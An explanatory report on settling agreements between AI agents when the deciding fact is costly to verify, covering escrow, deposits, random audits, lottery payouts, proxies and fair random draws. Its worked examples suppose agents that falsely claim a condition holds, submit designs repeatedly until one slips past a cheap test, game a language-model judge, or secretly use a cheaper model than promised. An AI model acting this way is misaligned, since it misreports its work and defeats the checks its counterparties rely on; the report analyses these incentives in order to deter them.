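# Agreements between AI agents that depend on facts too expensive to verify

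## Why settling an agreement can cost more than it is worth

A conditional agreement is a promise to pay if a stated fact turns out to be true. Examples include insurance, bets, rewards for finding software bugs, and a builder's fee that is due when the roof is finished. Several recent proposals would use such agreements between AI agents, which are programs that act for a person or firm with some freedom in how they do it. One agent would buy data, code or a calculation from another and pay if it passes a test.

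The *condition* is the statement whose truth decides whether money changes hands, and the *stake*, written S, is the amount. The *claimant* says the condition holds and asks for the money. The *counterparty* pays if the claim stands. Either party may be the *chooser*, who picked or worded the condition.

Buyer and seller each have reason to wait, because whoever pays or delivers first may get nothing in return. The old remedy is *escrow*, in which a third party, such as a solicitor in a house sale, holds the money until the matter is settled. An automated contract, usually called a smart contract, replaces the third party with a program. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common, each repeating the same steps so that none has to rely on another's result. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), a proposal for commerce among AI agents on blockchains, describes such a program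 as agreement, escrow agent and court in one. In its example, a hiring agent deposits the payment, a second agent does a computation and submits a cryptographic proof of having done it, and the program verifies the proof and releases the money.

That example works smoothly because a proof exists and the program can check it, but many conditions have no such proof. A program on a blockchain can read only what is on the ledger, and long calculations there are very expensive because every participating computer repeats them. For anything else, the program depends on an *oracle*, an outside source that an automated contract relies on for facts, such as a price feed, an electricity meter, or a panel of voters. Even with an oracle, somebody still has to find out whether the condition holds, or guess.

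### A threat nobody would carry out

Suppose agent A agrees to pay agent B $20 if an agreed program outputs YES on an agreed input. Running the program costs $100. For example, B might be selling A the design of a metal bracket, and the program might simulate ten years of load on it and output YES if the bracket does not crack. The $20 is held in escrow. B says the answer is YES, and A can either accept this or run the program.

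Let q be A's estimate of the probability that the claim is false, C the cost of running the program, and S the $20 payment. A check saves A an average of qS and costs C, so it is worth making only if q is greater than C/S. Here C/S is 5, and q can't be more than 1. Even if A were certain that B was lying, it would spend $100 to save $20 and end up $80 worse off than if it had paid. A may announce that it checks every claim, but B can do the same calculation and has no reason to believe it. B therefore claims YES whatever the program would output, and A pays $20 either way.

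The harm is larger than an occasional undeserved payment. Suppose a sound bracket is worth $30 to A, a cracked one is worth nothing, and half of B's designs are sound. If B claims the $20 payment only for sound brackets, A gains $10 half the time, or $5 on average. If B always claims it, A pays $20 for something worth $15 on average, so a sensible A will not sign. They could drop the condition and agree on a flat price of $12, which would suit A at those odds. But B would then be paid as much for a bad bracket as for a good one, so the share of sound designs would probably fall.

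B may have ordinary reasons to make this deal, even though it would also have to spend $100 to learn an answer worth $20. It may have already run the program for its own purposes, or it may be selling the same design to thirty buyers. It may not know the answer and simply be betting. Or it may have built the input so that it knew the answer from the start, which creates other problems.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for agents that hand tasks to one another, makes a similar calculation for the buyer. It adds up the overhead of negotiating, drawing up a contract and verifying the result, and finds a "complexity floor" below which this overhead can exceed the value of the task. Below that floor, it suggests, an agent may skip the protocol and have the task done directly. This is sensible advice for small tasks, but it doesn't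 help A, who would pay the same $100 to run the program itself.

Agents are likely to meet this problem more often than people because they can make many more small deals. Xu imagines an agent doing millions of tasks a day for fractions of a cent each, and almost any check costs more than that. Agents also have little legal recourse against each other, since nobody can sue a program, and its owner may be hard to find or not worth suing over $20.

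### Finding, proving and checking

So far we have assumed that checking means running the whole program again, which is often too pessimistic. The *finding cost*, C, is what it takes to work out from scratch whether the condition holds. The *proving cost* is the extra amount that a party who already knows the answer spends to produce evidence for it. The *checking cost* is what someone else then pays to check that evidence. A's threat failed because A could check only by paying the full finding cost. If B could supply evidence that cost $1 to check, A would have reason to check whenever it thought a claim had more than a 5 per cent chance of being false, however much the original run had cost.

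Finding a factor of a number can take much more work than checking one. Suppose the condition is that 8,051 has a factor other than 1 and itself. Someone who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5 and so on) finds one on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. If a claimant supplies 83, checking it takes one division, which gives exactly 97.

The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them becomes enormous with larger numbers. RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old list of factoring challenges, went unfactored until September 2026, when the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit factor. Confirming the result took a single division, as Hall pointed out in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* Later that month Stephen Weis used the AI model Claude to factor a 270-digit number from the same list, and printed both factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) for anyone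 to multiply. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year. A laptop can multiply the factors in a tiny fraction of a second. Whoever finds a factor has almost no extra work to do to prove it, because the factor is itself the evidence.

The P versus NP problem is whether such gaps are unavoidable, or whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can always quickly find one too. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate it with a Sudoku, which may be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another.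 Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a proposed group requires looking up only 44,850 pairs.

P versus NP remains open, though most computer scientists expect that finding a solution is harder than checking one. Either way, an agreement depends on the cheapest method the parties know today, and that can change. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The US agencies that announced this saw no immediate and widespread threat. Still, a $100 cost for finding a solution is an estimate based on the best known methods, and one party's estimate may be out of date.

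Suppose the Facebook agreement instead pays if *no* such group of 300 exists. A claimant who has done the entire search and knows the answer has no short evidence to show for it. Absence can sometimes be proved briefly. For example, if four countries on a map all border each other, three colours are not enough to give neighbours different colours, and pointing to those four countries proves it. But for the group of friends, and for thousands of related problems, nobody knows a kind of evidence for absence that is always short, and most specialists doubt that one exists. The same question can therefore take little work to settle when the answer is yes and an impractical amount when it is no, so it matters which answer the agreement pays for.

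Evidence that a machine can check can also be very long. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models in November 2026 runs to 17.4 million lines (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Nobody has to understand the proof to check it, but a computer has to work through it.

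The bracket simulation is awkward for a different reason. Each moment of the ten years depends on the moment before, so the obvious way to find the final state is to compute every state leading up to it. B's result is a single word, YES, which doesn't show whether B did the work. B could hand over a log of every intermediate state, but checking the whole log would take about as much computation as the run. The parties also can't generally tell in advance whether a shortcut exists. Suppose a procedure starts with 7, squares it, adds 1, keeps only the last fifty digits, and repeats these steps on the result, a million times in all. We can tell that the final number is odd without running the procedure, because each round turns an odd number into an even one and an even number into an odd one, and a million is even. A party who spotted this pattern would know at once whether the final number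 is even, while a party who missed it would face the full calculation. No such shortcut is apparent for finding out whether the final number is divisible by 7.

Cryptographers have built proof systems that produce short proofs for long runs, but producing a proof may cost more than the stake. For tasks that are too costly to verify, Tomašev and colleagues instead recommend dividing the task until each part can be verified with an available check. If the bracket run is cut into a hundred stretches, each one costs about $1 to check. Checking all hundred still costs $100, so the division helps A only if it can leave most of them unchecked.

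### Four kinds of condition

Conditions also differ in how they would be checked. The $20 agreement depends on *the output of a fixed computation*. Once the parties have fixed the program, the input and the starting value for any random numbers, there is one right answer, and the only obstacle to getting it is the $100 price.

*Whether a solution exists* is just as definite, but there is no set way to find the answer. The checker does the same division whether the claimant found a factor by hard work, found it by luck, or already knew it from multiplying two primes to make the number.

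A condition may instead concern the other agent's code. The standard setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a solution that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. The program cooperates if the two texts are identical and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player alters it to betray, the other's program betrays too, so neither gains by altering it. The check takes very little computation because it only compares two texts.

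A condition that requires a program's code to match an exact text is easy to check but fragile. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes criticised programs of this family in 2012 because they cooperate only with the exact programs that the solution prescribes. Renaming a variable ends cooperation, even though the behaviour is the same. Caspar Oesterheld's later design, which DiGiovanni and Clifton extend, depends on behaviour instead. With a small probability ε the program cooperates outright; otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of them cooperates outright, which takes 1/ε program runs on average, or twenty if ε is 0.05. The sturdier condition therefore takes more computation to check. For programs in general, it may be impossible to check that a program will never betray another.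 By a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, apart from trivial properties that all programs have or all lack.

Agents also need to know whether the text they are shown is the program that actually runs, and Xu points to secure processors that can attest to this. Showing the text may also harm an agent in ways unrelated to computing. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a country could avert a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but it refuses because the inspectors would also learn where it is weak. An agent's code might likewise contain the lowest price it would accept. They propose that an agent commit to disclosing only to a counterpart whose own commitment meets set terms, though they present this as an ideal beyond the systems of the time.

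That leaves *judgements of quality or meaning*, such as whether a summary is faithful or a logo compelling. Tomašev and colleagues rightly treat a task's subjectivity as separate from the cost of verifying it, since more computing would not settle whether a logo is compelling. The parties can instead name a judge. If the judge is a particular language model with fixed instructions and settings, the condition depends only on the output of a fixed computation, which may be cheap to check. But a seller can then work on getting the required output from the model instead of making a better logo.

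### What any remedy has to settle

Tomašev and colleagues list four broad methods of checking: inspecting the result directly, hiring a trusted auditor, demanding a cryptographic proof, and relying on a consensus among parties with something to gain or lose. Somebody has to pay for any of these. A would not spend $100 of its own money to expose a $20 lie, but it might if B had to refund the $100 when caught. A $100 check on every deal would be absurd, but the same check on one deal in fifty, picked at random, costs an average of $2 a deal. The parties also need to ask who chose the condition, because that agent may have noticed that the final number must be odd, while the other sees only a million steps of arithmetic.

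## Checking at random and raising the deposit

Economists have studied agreements of this kind since the 1970s under the name *costly state verification*. One party knows how things turned out, and the other can find out only at a cost. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) used the idea to explain why loans and insurance policies are so simple. For example, a firm usually promises its lender one fixed sum rather than a different payment for every level of profit.

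In Townsend's model, a firm has an uncertain income that its lender can't observe. An audit reveals the income without error, at the firm's expense. Before anyone knows the income, the two agree which incomes will be audited and what the firm will pay in each case. The firm then learns its income and announces whether there will be an audit. Townsend proved that the firm keeps to such a contract only if the payment is the same for every unaudited income. Otherwise the firm would act as if it had the unaudited income with the lowest payment. When there is an audit, the payment plus the cost of the audit must also be less than that fixed payment, or the firm would make the fixed payment to avoid the audit.

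Under some further assumptions, such as a fixed audit cost and a lender who doesn't mind risk, the best contract is a loan with bankruptcy, which calls for an audit only when income falls below a certain level. A firm that owes $110 can pay it without an audit, but if it declares that it can't pay, an accountant finds out how much it has left.

The same mathematics describes an insurance policy with a deductible, under which policyholders bear small losses themselves and file a claim only if the payout exceeds the cost of verifying it. Under that rule, the bracket agreement would never come about, because its $20 payment is less than the $100 cost of the check.

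### Random audits

Townsend's own paper offers a way around this. He took a case with two possible incomes and a contract that requires an audit of every report of the low one. A high-income firm that reports the low income is always caught and left with nothing. This penalty is more than enough to keep the firm honest, so the auditor can skip some audits without tempting it to lie, and the parties can share the saving. Townsend supposed that an agreed "machine (urn)" would decide which reports to audit, and he noted that bank inspectors and tax authorities already work partly at random. He also observed that if there is no limit to how severe penalties can be, the audit rate can be as close to zero as anyone likes. He added in a footnote that it can't reach zero, because then nothing would deter cheating.

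The economist Gary Becker had already made a broader argument of this kind about crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). He treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the likelihood and size of the punishment. Catching them takes police and courts, while a large fine costs little more to impose than a small one. A government can therefore spend less on detection and keep the average punishment the same by punishing those it convicts more heavily. Becker noted, though, that people with experience of the courts generally think the probability of conviction matters more to offenders than the severity of the sentence, as would be the case if offenders like taking risks.

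In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) study an auditor who wants money from someone whose wealth it doesn't know. The chance of an audit depends on the wealth that person reports. Neither side minds risk, the only penalties are in money, and the auditor can't end up paying the other side. Border and Sobel proved that an efficient scheme charges people more if they report more wealth, but audits them less often. The audits are random, and people found to have told the truth get a rebate. Taking money first and returning it when an audit confirms the report works much like a deposit.

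In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied insurance for people who dislike risk and whose income takes one of a finite number of values. They found that in the best contract the insurer audits some reports at random, and that it is generally best to reward people whose reports prove true. In *Optimal Smart Contracts with Costly Verification* (2019), Mamageishvili and Schlegel attribute the random audits to the insured people's dislike of risk.

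### How large the deposit must be

Suppose B places a deposit D in escrow next to A's $20 and loses it if a check shows that its claim is false. After B has claimed YES, the escrow program orders a full run with probability p. There is no need to check a NO, since B gains nothing by it. If B knows that the bracket cracks and claims YES anyway, it collects S with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p. The lie doesn't pay if

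(1 − p)S ≤ pD, or equivalently D ≥ S(1 − p)/p.

With p at 2 per cent, checking costs an average of $2 a claim and the deposit must be at least $980. With p at 10 per cent, checking costs an average of $10 and the deposit can fall to $180. A gains $10 on each sound bracket it buys for $20, so it can afford to spend $2 on checking, but spending $10 would use up its whole gain.

If the deposit is exactly $980, B does equally well by lying and by staying silent, so the deposit should be slightly larger. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of how such a tie can matter. An agent earns 1 by telling the truth and 2 by making a false claim, and pays a penalty of 4 if the auditor checks a false claim. The two options are equal when the audit rate is 25 per cent. Das and colleagues assume that tied agents choose whatever is worst for the auditor, so a rate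 of 25 per cent fails. Any higher rate works, but there is always a rate slightly closer to 25 per cent that also works and costs less, so no rate is exactly the best. This is harmless in practice, because the auditor can set a rate as close to 25 per cent as it wants.

More seriously, a deposit set by this formula deters only claimants who know that their claims are false. If B hasn't run the program and thinks the bracket has an even chance of being sound, a YES earns it $20 half the time and breaks even on average the other half, so B will claim. To deter this guess at a 2 per cent audit rate, the deposit must be $1,980. In general, if the claimant puts the probability of being right at b, the deposit must be at least S(1/(1 − b) − p)/p. This minimum rises steeply as b approaches 1, so deposits are a poor defence against a claimant who is careless but usually right.

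### The price of tied-up money

Taken literally, Becker's argument implies that the audit rate should be as close to zero as possible. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, however, B would have to deposit $199,980 to earn $20, and it could have used that money elsewhere. Let r be the cost of tying up one dollar for the length of the agreement. At 5 per cent annual interest, r is about 0.1 per cent for an agreement that lasts a week.

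The best audit rate can be worked out here from the two costs. Checking costs pC on average, and the smallest sufficient deposit costs rS(1 − p)/p, so the total is

pC + rS/p − rS.

As p rises, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives a best audit rate of p* = √(rS/C) and a total cost of 2√(rSC) − rS. In the bracket agreement rS is only two cents, so the total is about 2√(rSC). The table shows the rounded figures for S = $20, C = $100 and r = 0.1 per cent.

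| Audit rate | Average cost of checking | Deposit | Cost of deposit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.50 | $3,980 | $3.98 | $4.48 |
| 1.414% (best) | $1.41 | $1,394 | $1.39 | $2.81 |
| 2% | $2.00 | $980 | $0.98 | $2.98 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $180 | $0.18 | $10.18 |

Because of the square root, a check can cost many times the stake before settling the agreement costs as much as the stake itself. With $20 at stake and the money tied up for a week, the check could cost about $5,000 before reaching that point. Settling costs much more when the wait is long. If the deposit stays in escrow for a year, r is 5 per cent, the best audit rate is 10 per cent, and settling the original $20 agreement costs $19.

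Mamageishvili and Schlegel derived a formula of the same form for a smart contract. A seller sends a file to a buyer outside the blockchain and reports this to the contract. With probability α the contract requires proof, which costs the seller c. The unit of money is what the seller would save by not sending the file, and a fraction δ of any deposit is lost through the wait. They proved that the deposits must total 1/α + c, and that the best α is √(δ/((1 − δ)c)), or 1 if that is smaller. With the bracket's figures, this gives an audit rate of 1.4 per cent and deposits of about $1,510. At the same audit rate, the deposits would be $100 lower if the seller did not have to recover the cost of the proof.

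They also consider a contract in which the buyer reports whether the file arrived. The threat of a check is then enough, and no check takes place as long as both parties are truthful. The deposits can also fall to the larger of 1 and c, which would be $100 here. But a buyer can see at no cost whether a file has arrived, while A doesn't know whether the bracket cracks.

### Settling by lottery

In Mamageishvili and Schlegel's contract, the buyer can put up all the money. In the version that is best for the buyer, the seller posts nothing and receives the whole sum only if the contract requires proof and the seller supplies it. Otherwise, the seller receives nothing.

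This turns the agreement about the bracket into a lottery. With probability p someone runs the program, and if the output is YES, A pays S/p, which is $1,000 when p is 2 per cent. Otherwise the agreement is cancelled and neither side pays anything. B still earns $20 on average from a true claim and nothing from a false one.

The lottery and the deposit are two ends of one range of contracts. Suppose B receives U if there is no check and V if it passes one, and loses D if it fails. For a true claim to earn S on average, (1 − p)U + pV must equal S. For a false claim not to pay, (1 − p)U can't exceed pD. Together these conditions require V + D to be at least S/p, which is $1,000 here, so B must end up at least $1,000 better off by passing a check than by failing it. With the deposit, B gains $20 if it passes and loses $980 if it fails. With the lottery, it gains $1,000 or nothing. Both need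 $1,000 in escrow but differ in who supplies it. Border and Sobel's rebates fall between the two.

Cryptographers first used lotteries of this kind to make tiny payments affordable. Wheeler (1997), in *Transactions using bets*, proposed replacing part of a small payment with a bet to reduce overhead, and Ronald Rivest published a fuller scheme the same year, based on electronic lottery tickets. *A Survey of Probabilistic Micropayment Schemes* gives the example of a provider that charges one cent per megabyte. A separate payment for each cent would be too expensive, so for each megabyte the user pays $10 with probability 1/1000. The early schemes relied on a bank or card company to coordinate the payments, which is one reason they were little used, according to *Micropayments for Decentralized Currencies*. Later versions replaced the bank with a cryptocurrency. The bracket lottery differs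 from all these schemes because it saves the cost of finding out who should receive the money rather than the cost of moving it.

In a bet or an insurance policy, only the money matters, so the lottery can replace the original agreement as long as neither side minds the risk. It works less well when A also wants to know whether the claim is true. B loses nothing by claiming YES for a cracked bracket, so A pays the right amount on average but still doesn't know which brackets to build. With even a small deposit, a B that knows the answer would lose money on average by lying.

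A larger prize allows a lower audit rate, and *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proves that many such problems therefore have no best contract. In its example, a customer buys computer code from an AI service that might secretly use a cheaper model than it promised. Compiling the code gives a free but rough indication of quality, and the customer can also pay a programmer to inspect it. If the customer can commit to random inspections, it can always inspect less often and raise the payment after a good inspection. The service has the same incentive to do good work, and the customer saves money. Repeating this brings the customer's profit ever closer to what it would be if inspections were free, while the largest payment grows without limit.

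Garbuz and colleagues regard such contracts as impractical, because no customer has an unlimited budget and even slight risk aversion would put the seller off. Their model leaves out the cost of holding money ready. The calculation above has a best audit rate because it includes that cost. They show that a best contract also exists if the customer isn't allowed to pay more after an inspection than without one, or if it can't commit to an inspection rate. Forbidding the higher payment would rule out the bracket lottery and leave the deposit as the only deterrent.

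### Sharing one check

If B sells the same design to thirty buyers, all thirty payments depend on the same run. One $100 check then covers $600 of payments and costs each buyer $3.33, so they could afford to check every time. Each buyer would prefer the others to pay for the check, but the escrow program can collect everyone's share in advance.

Pooling can also cover different designs from the same seller. Suppose B claims YES for N brackets and A puts $20 in escrow for each. The program picks one claim at random and has it checked. If it is true, B receives all N payments, and if it is false, B receives none. When m of the claims are true, B has an m/N chance of receiving $20 × N, which is $20 × m on average. B would earn the same by making only the true claims, so it gains nothing by adding false ones. This calculation, which is also this report's own, means that the payments can replace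 the deposit, apart from a token amount that makes adding false claims worse than leaving them out. With fifty claims, the check costs $2 a claim and $1,000 is at risk, compared with $49,000 for fifty separate deposits. However, B must wait for the whole batch, and one mistaken audit could cost it fifty payments.

Claims from unrelated agents are harder to pool, since an honest agent is unlikely to agree to lose its payment over a stranger's lie. If each agent posts its own deposit and the budget for checks is fixed, lying can become profitable when other agents lie, because each claim is less likely to be checked. Suppose a hundred agents have one bracket each, half of the brackets are sound, and there is money for one check. If only the agents with sound brackets claim, each claim has a 2 per cent chance of being checked, and a $980 deposit is just enough to make lying unprofitable. If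 everyone claims, the chance falls to 1 per cent and a false claim gains $10 on average.

Das and colleagues guard against outcomes like this by assuming that claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. They prove that, even then, larger penalties and cheaper audits never make the auditor worse off if it pays separately for each check. In the example, a $2 fee on every claim would solve the problem because the money for checks would grow with the number of claims.

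Random checks can also cover parts of a single claim. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes AI agents that give checkable reasons for their actions. Another agent audits them with a set probability, checking a limited number of randomly chosen reasons. For the bracket, B could hand over its record of the simulation, and A could check two of the hundred stretches for $2. This would catch most records with mistakes throughout. But a dishonest B needs to falsify only one stretch, which A would have a 2 per cent chance of finding. A full run for one claim in fifty would give A the same chance of catching B at the same average cost.

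### Small purses and large risks

If an agent can deposit only $50, at least 29 per cent of its claims must be checked, since p can't be less than S/(S + D). Checking would cost an average of about $29 for each $20 payment. If A pays for the checks, it gains nothing from dealing with an agent that can deposit $180 or less. Threatening a larger fine doesn't help if the agent's owner can't be found, so Mamageishvili and Schlegel require every payment to come out of money already in escrow. The lottery lets a poor seller take part, but only if the buyer can put up $1,000.

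The lottery also makes income uneven. In fifty agreements at a 2 per cent audit rate, an honest B expects one payment of $1,000 but has a 36 per cent chance of receiving none. In five hundred agreements, that chance falls to about 1 in 24,000, though B's income will still often be a third above or below the average. In *Micropayments, redux*, a mailing-list discussion of lottery payments, Wagner (2002) argued that the risk was no obstacle in practice because large departures from the average quickly become very unlikely. Chown (2002) replied that people behave oddly around risk. They pay £1 for a lottery ticket worth 50p on average, yet nobody would pay £1 for a 50p coin. An agent that makes thousands of small deals could rely on Wagner's argument more easily than most people, but a newly launched agent with enough money for ten deals could not.

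### Audits that punish the honest

When a service audits AI models at random, there is also a risk that the check itself goes wrong. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which an operator runs a language model and publishes an encrypted, signed record of each request and answer. In a *light audit*, a few randomly chosen computers repeat a request and compare the answers. The operator can't lose its deposit in a light audit, so the audit deters cheating only if someone follows up a mismatch with a full challenge, in which a larger committee repeats the run and the operator can lose its deposit. If G is the gain from cheating, Alves and colleagues want the probability of a challenge to exceed G/(G + D), which is the deposit condition above with G in place of S.

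Repeating a run isn't always a fair test, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and a tiny difference can change a model's answer. Alves and colleagues fixed the type of processor, the software and the random seed, and every output matched exactly in 10,000 runs on two machines. When they compared two types of processor, the outputs never matched exactly. Faulty memory also caused mismatches during testing until they turned on error correction. An auditor who checked for exact matches on a different type of processor from the operator's would therefore fail every honest operator.

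Suppose an audit wrongly fails a true claim with probability f. With the smallest sufficient deposit, an honest B loses p × f × (S + D) on average. Because p(S + D) equals S, this average loss is fS whatever the audit rate. If one audit in a hundred is wrong, B loses an average of 20 cents a claim. At a 2 per cent audit rate, that average reflects a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing $1,000. A lower audit rate makes these wrongful losses rarer but larger, so an agent that dislikes risk may prefer more frequent audits and a smaller deposit. Running the audit a second time before B loses the deposit would cost little, because it is needed only after a failure.

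### Who audits, and who draws the lot

This arrangement runs into the *verifier's dilemma*. If the deposit deters B from lying, every check confirms a true claim, so A would rather skip the check than spend $100 to learn what it already believes. But if B expects A to skip the check, lying becomes profitable again.

Suppose A decides for itself when to check and keeps any deposit that B forfeits. Catching a lie then earns A the $980 deposit and saves it the $20 payment, a total gain of $1,000. A will spend $100 on a check only if at least one claim in ten is false. The two sides therefore settle where A checks 2 per cent of claims and 10 per cent of claims are false. A deposit of $9,980 would reduce false claims to 1 per cent. If the forfeited deposit went to someone else, A would gain only $20 from catching a lie and would never check. *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government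 Benefits Programs* (2024) models a benefits office in a similar position, which audits only when it expects to gain more than the audit costs. If that cost varies and applicants can't see it, the audits appear random to them even though the office doesn't choose them at random.

An auditor can escape the dilemma by giving up the choice of whether to check. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, showed that a government unable to commit to tax audits can do as well as one that can, by delegating the audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly visible totals. An escrow program could similarly collect $2 from each agreement in advance and spend it on checks whether or not A still wants them. It would still have to hire someone to do the $100 run, and that person could keep the fee and report YES without doing it.

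The parties also need a fair way to decide which claims to check. The draw must come after B has made its claim, or B could lie whenever it knew that no check was coming. Neither party should be able to control the draw. For a 1 in 50 chance, each agent can secretly pick a number from 0 to 49, add a long string of random digits, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes its choice without showing it. Both then reveal their numbers, and they check the claim if the sum is divisible by 50. As long as one of them picked at random, the other can't affect the odds. *Probabalistic Payments in Bitcoin using OP_SIZE* (Rubin, 2017) describes a design from 2015 that uses a joint coin flip of this kind to decide payments in Bitcoin.

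The agent that reveals its number second learns the result before the other agent does. If B goes second and sees that a check is coming, it may refuse to reveal its number. The agreement can treat B's silence as a failed check, so that B loses its deposit, and A's silence as consent to pay.

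## Escrow terms that make a check seldom necessary

Besides setting a price, an audit rate and a deposit, two agents can base the payment on a different fact that costs less to check, agree in advance who gets the money if nobody proves anything, or each put money at risk. Suitable terms reduce how often somebody has to pay for the $100 run, though its price stays the same.

### Paying on a cheaper signal

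The economist Oliver Hart used his own book to explain why some facts don't work well as contract terms. Any reader can judge the book's quality, but neither Hart nor his publisher could easily prove it in court, so they tied his royalties to things like sales (quoted in Scott and Triantis, 2005, *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of Contract Design*). Sales are a *proxy* here, a fact that stands in for the one the parties care about.

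For the bracket, a proxy might be a coarse simulation that costs 50 cents, passes 90 per cent of sound brackets and fails 90 per cent of cracked ones. Suppose A pays $20 for each design that passes and builds only those. Out of a hundred designs, fifty pass, and 45 of those are sound. A gets brackets worth $1,350, pays B $1,000 and spends $50 on tests, for a gain of $3 a design. With no test A would lose $5 a design, and with a full run on every design it would lose $95. The coarse test is worth using as long as it is right more than 70 per cent of the time. But this assumes that a cracked bracket is worthless but does no damage. If each one that A builds does $60 of damage, the five that pass cancel the gain.

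Under these terms B still earns $2 on average from a cracked design, and only $18 from a sound one. A small deposit corrects both. Suppose the test is right with probability a, and B receives P if its design passes and loses L if it fails. A sound design earns $20 on average, and a cracked one earns nothing, if

P = aS/(2a − 1) and L = (1 − a)S/(2a − 1).

| Accuracy of the test | Payment for a pass | Deposit lost for a fail |
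|---|---|---|
| 99% | $20.20 | $0.20 |
| 90% | $22.50 | $2.50 |
| 75% | $30 | $10 |
| 60% | $60 | $40 |

If the test is right only 50 per cent of the time, no set of payments works, because the result is a coin toss. If it is right 90 per cent of the time and the deposit is slightly above $2.50, B has no reason to submit a design it knows to be cracked, so A can build even the submitted brackets that fail the test. This arrangement costs 50 cents a claim, while the cheapest random audit cost $2.81 and needed a deposit of $1,394. Discouraging B from guessing at even odds takes a payment of $25 and a deposit of $25.

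These terms work only if B doesn't know which designs will pass, but B can run the coarse simulation too. One cracked design in ten passes, so B needs ten tries on average to find one that does. The tries cost B $5, and it then collects $22.50. The test still gives the right result for 90 per cent of ordinary designs, but it is wrong about every cracked design that A now receives. A larger deposit doesn't help, because B never submits a design that will fail the test.

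A could draw the test's loads at random after B has submitted the design. That restores the uncertainty if the errors come from the particular loads, but not if the coarse simulation overlooks the same kind of crack every time. A proxy is fairly safe if a party would lose more by manipulating it than it would gain. Hart's royalties were safer for this reason. He could have raised his sales by buying copies, but each copy cost more than the royalty on it.

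### Precise terms, vague terms and the cost of complaining

Scott and Triantis divide the cost of a contract into a front end, where the parties think of what might happen and write terms for it, and a back end, where somebody establishes what did happen. Commercial contracts are full of vague phrases such as "best efforts", although economists had tended to treat a fact as either provable in court or not, and to assume that contracts would leave out the unprovable ones. Scott and Triantis argue that these phrases move cost from the front end to the back end, since the parties would have to consider every possible situation in advance, while a court has to consider only the one that occurred. The parties can also narrow a vague term with examples. A restaurant franchisee might promise its best efforts to protect the brand, including keeping the restaurant clean.

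*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006) treats a vague term as leaving the choice of proxy to the court. This helps A because B can't tune a design to a test that nobody has chosen yet. But somebody then has to make that choice in each dispute, which is expensive for a $20 payment. Agents that make the same deal thousands of times have more reason to write one precise template and spread its cost over all the deals.

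The timing of the costs also affects how detailed the terms should be. In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) model a buyer who can fine a supplier only with proof that it broke the contract. The buyer pays for every pair of actions that its evidence can tell apart. They prove that if the buyer pays these costs in advance, as with drafting, the best contract has a limited number of tiers, even if the costs are small. The benefit of splitting a tier shrinks with the cube of its width, while the cost shrinks only with the square, so at some point further detail isn't worth it. If the buyer pays only when it produces evidence, the best contract has a separate term for every level of performance, even if the costs are large.

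This result goes against the usual explanation that contracts are crude because enforcing them is expensive. For the bracket, it means the $100 run isn't in itself a reason to base B's pay on a bare YES or NO. B could instead earn a little more for each extra month the bracket lasts. Writing such a scale takes work, which is a reason to use fewer steps, though a shared template would reduce that work.

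A costly check can be better than a free one. Choi and Triantis (2008) show in *Completing Contracts in the Shadow of Costly Verification* that the cost of going to court discourages weak lawsuits, as long as the judgment depends at least partly on what the other side did. Suppose A has used the bracket for a few months and knows whether it cracked, but a court would get this wrong one time in four. Suing costs $8 and winning brings $20. A expects to win $15 if the bracket cracked, so it sues, but only $5 if the bracket held, so it doesn't, and an honest B never faces the court's mistakes. If A could instead use a free test that is wrong one time in ten, it would demand one every time, and an honest B would lose $2 on average.

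The screen works only if complaining costs between $5 and $15. A $100 hearing with the same error rate would need damages of between $133 and $400. In an escrow agreement, a deposit that A forfeits if it loses the case could also screen out bad complaints, and A would usually get it back if its complaint was right. Both methods work only if A knows the truth. If A knows nothing about the bracket, the cost of complaining discourages good complaints as much as bad ones.

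### Who gets the money if nobody proves anything

An escrow program needs a rule for what to do if neither agent submits proof by the deadline. If it pays B by default, A has to prove that the bracket cracks, and if it refunds A, B has to prove that the bracket is sound. Neither agent will pay for the full run with only $20 at stake, so the condition has no effect. Depending on the default, B always gets the $20 or A always gets B's work for free.

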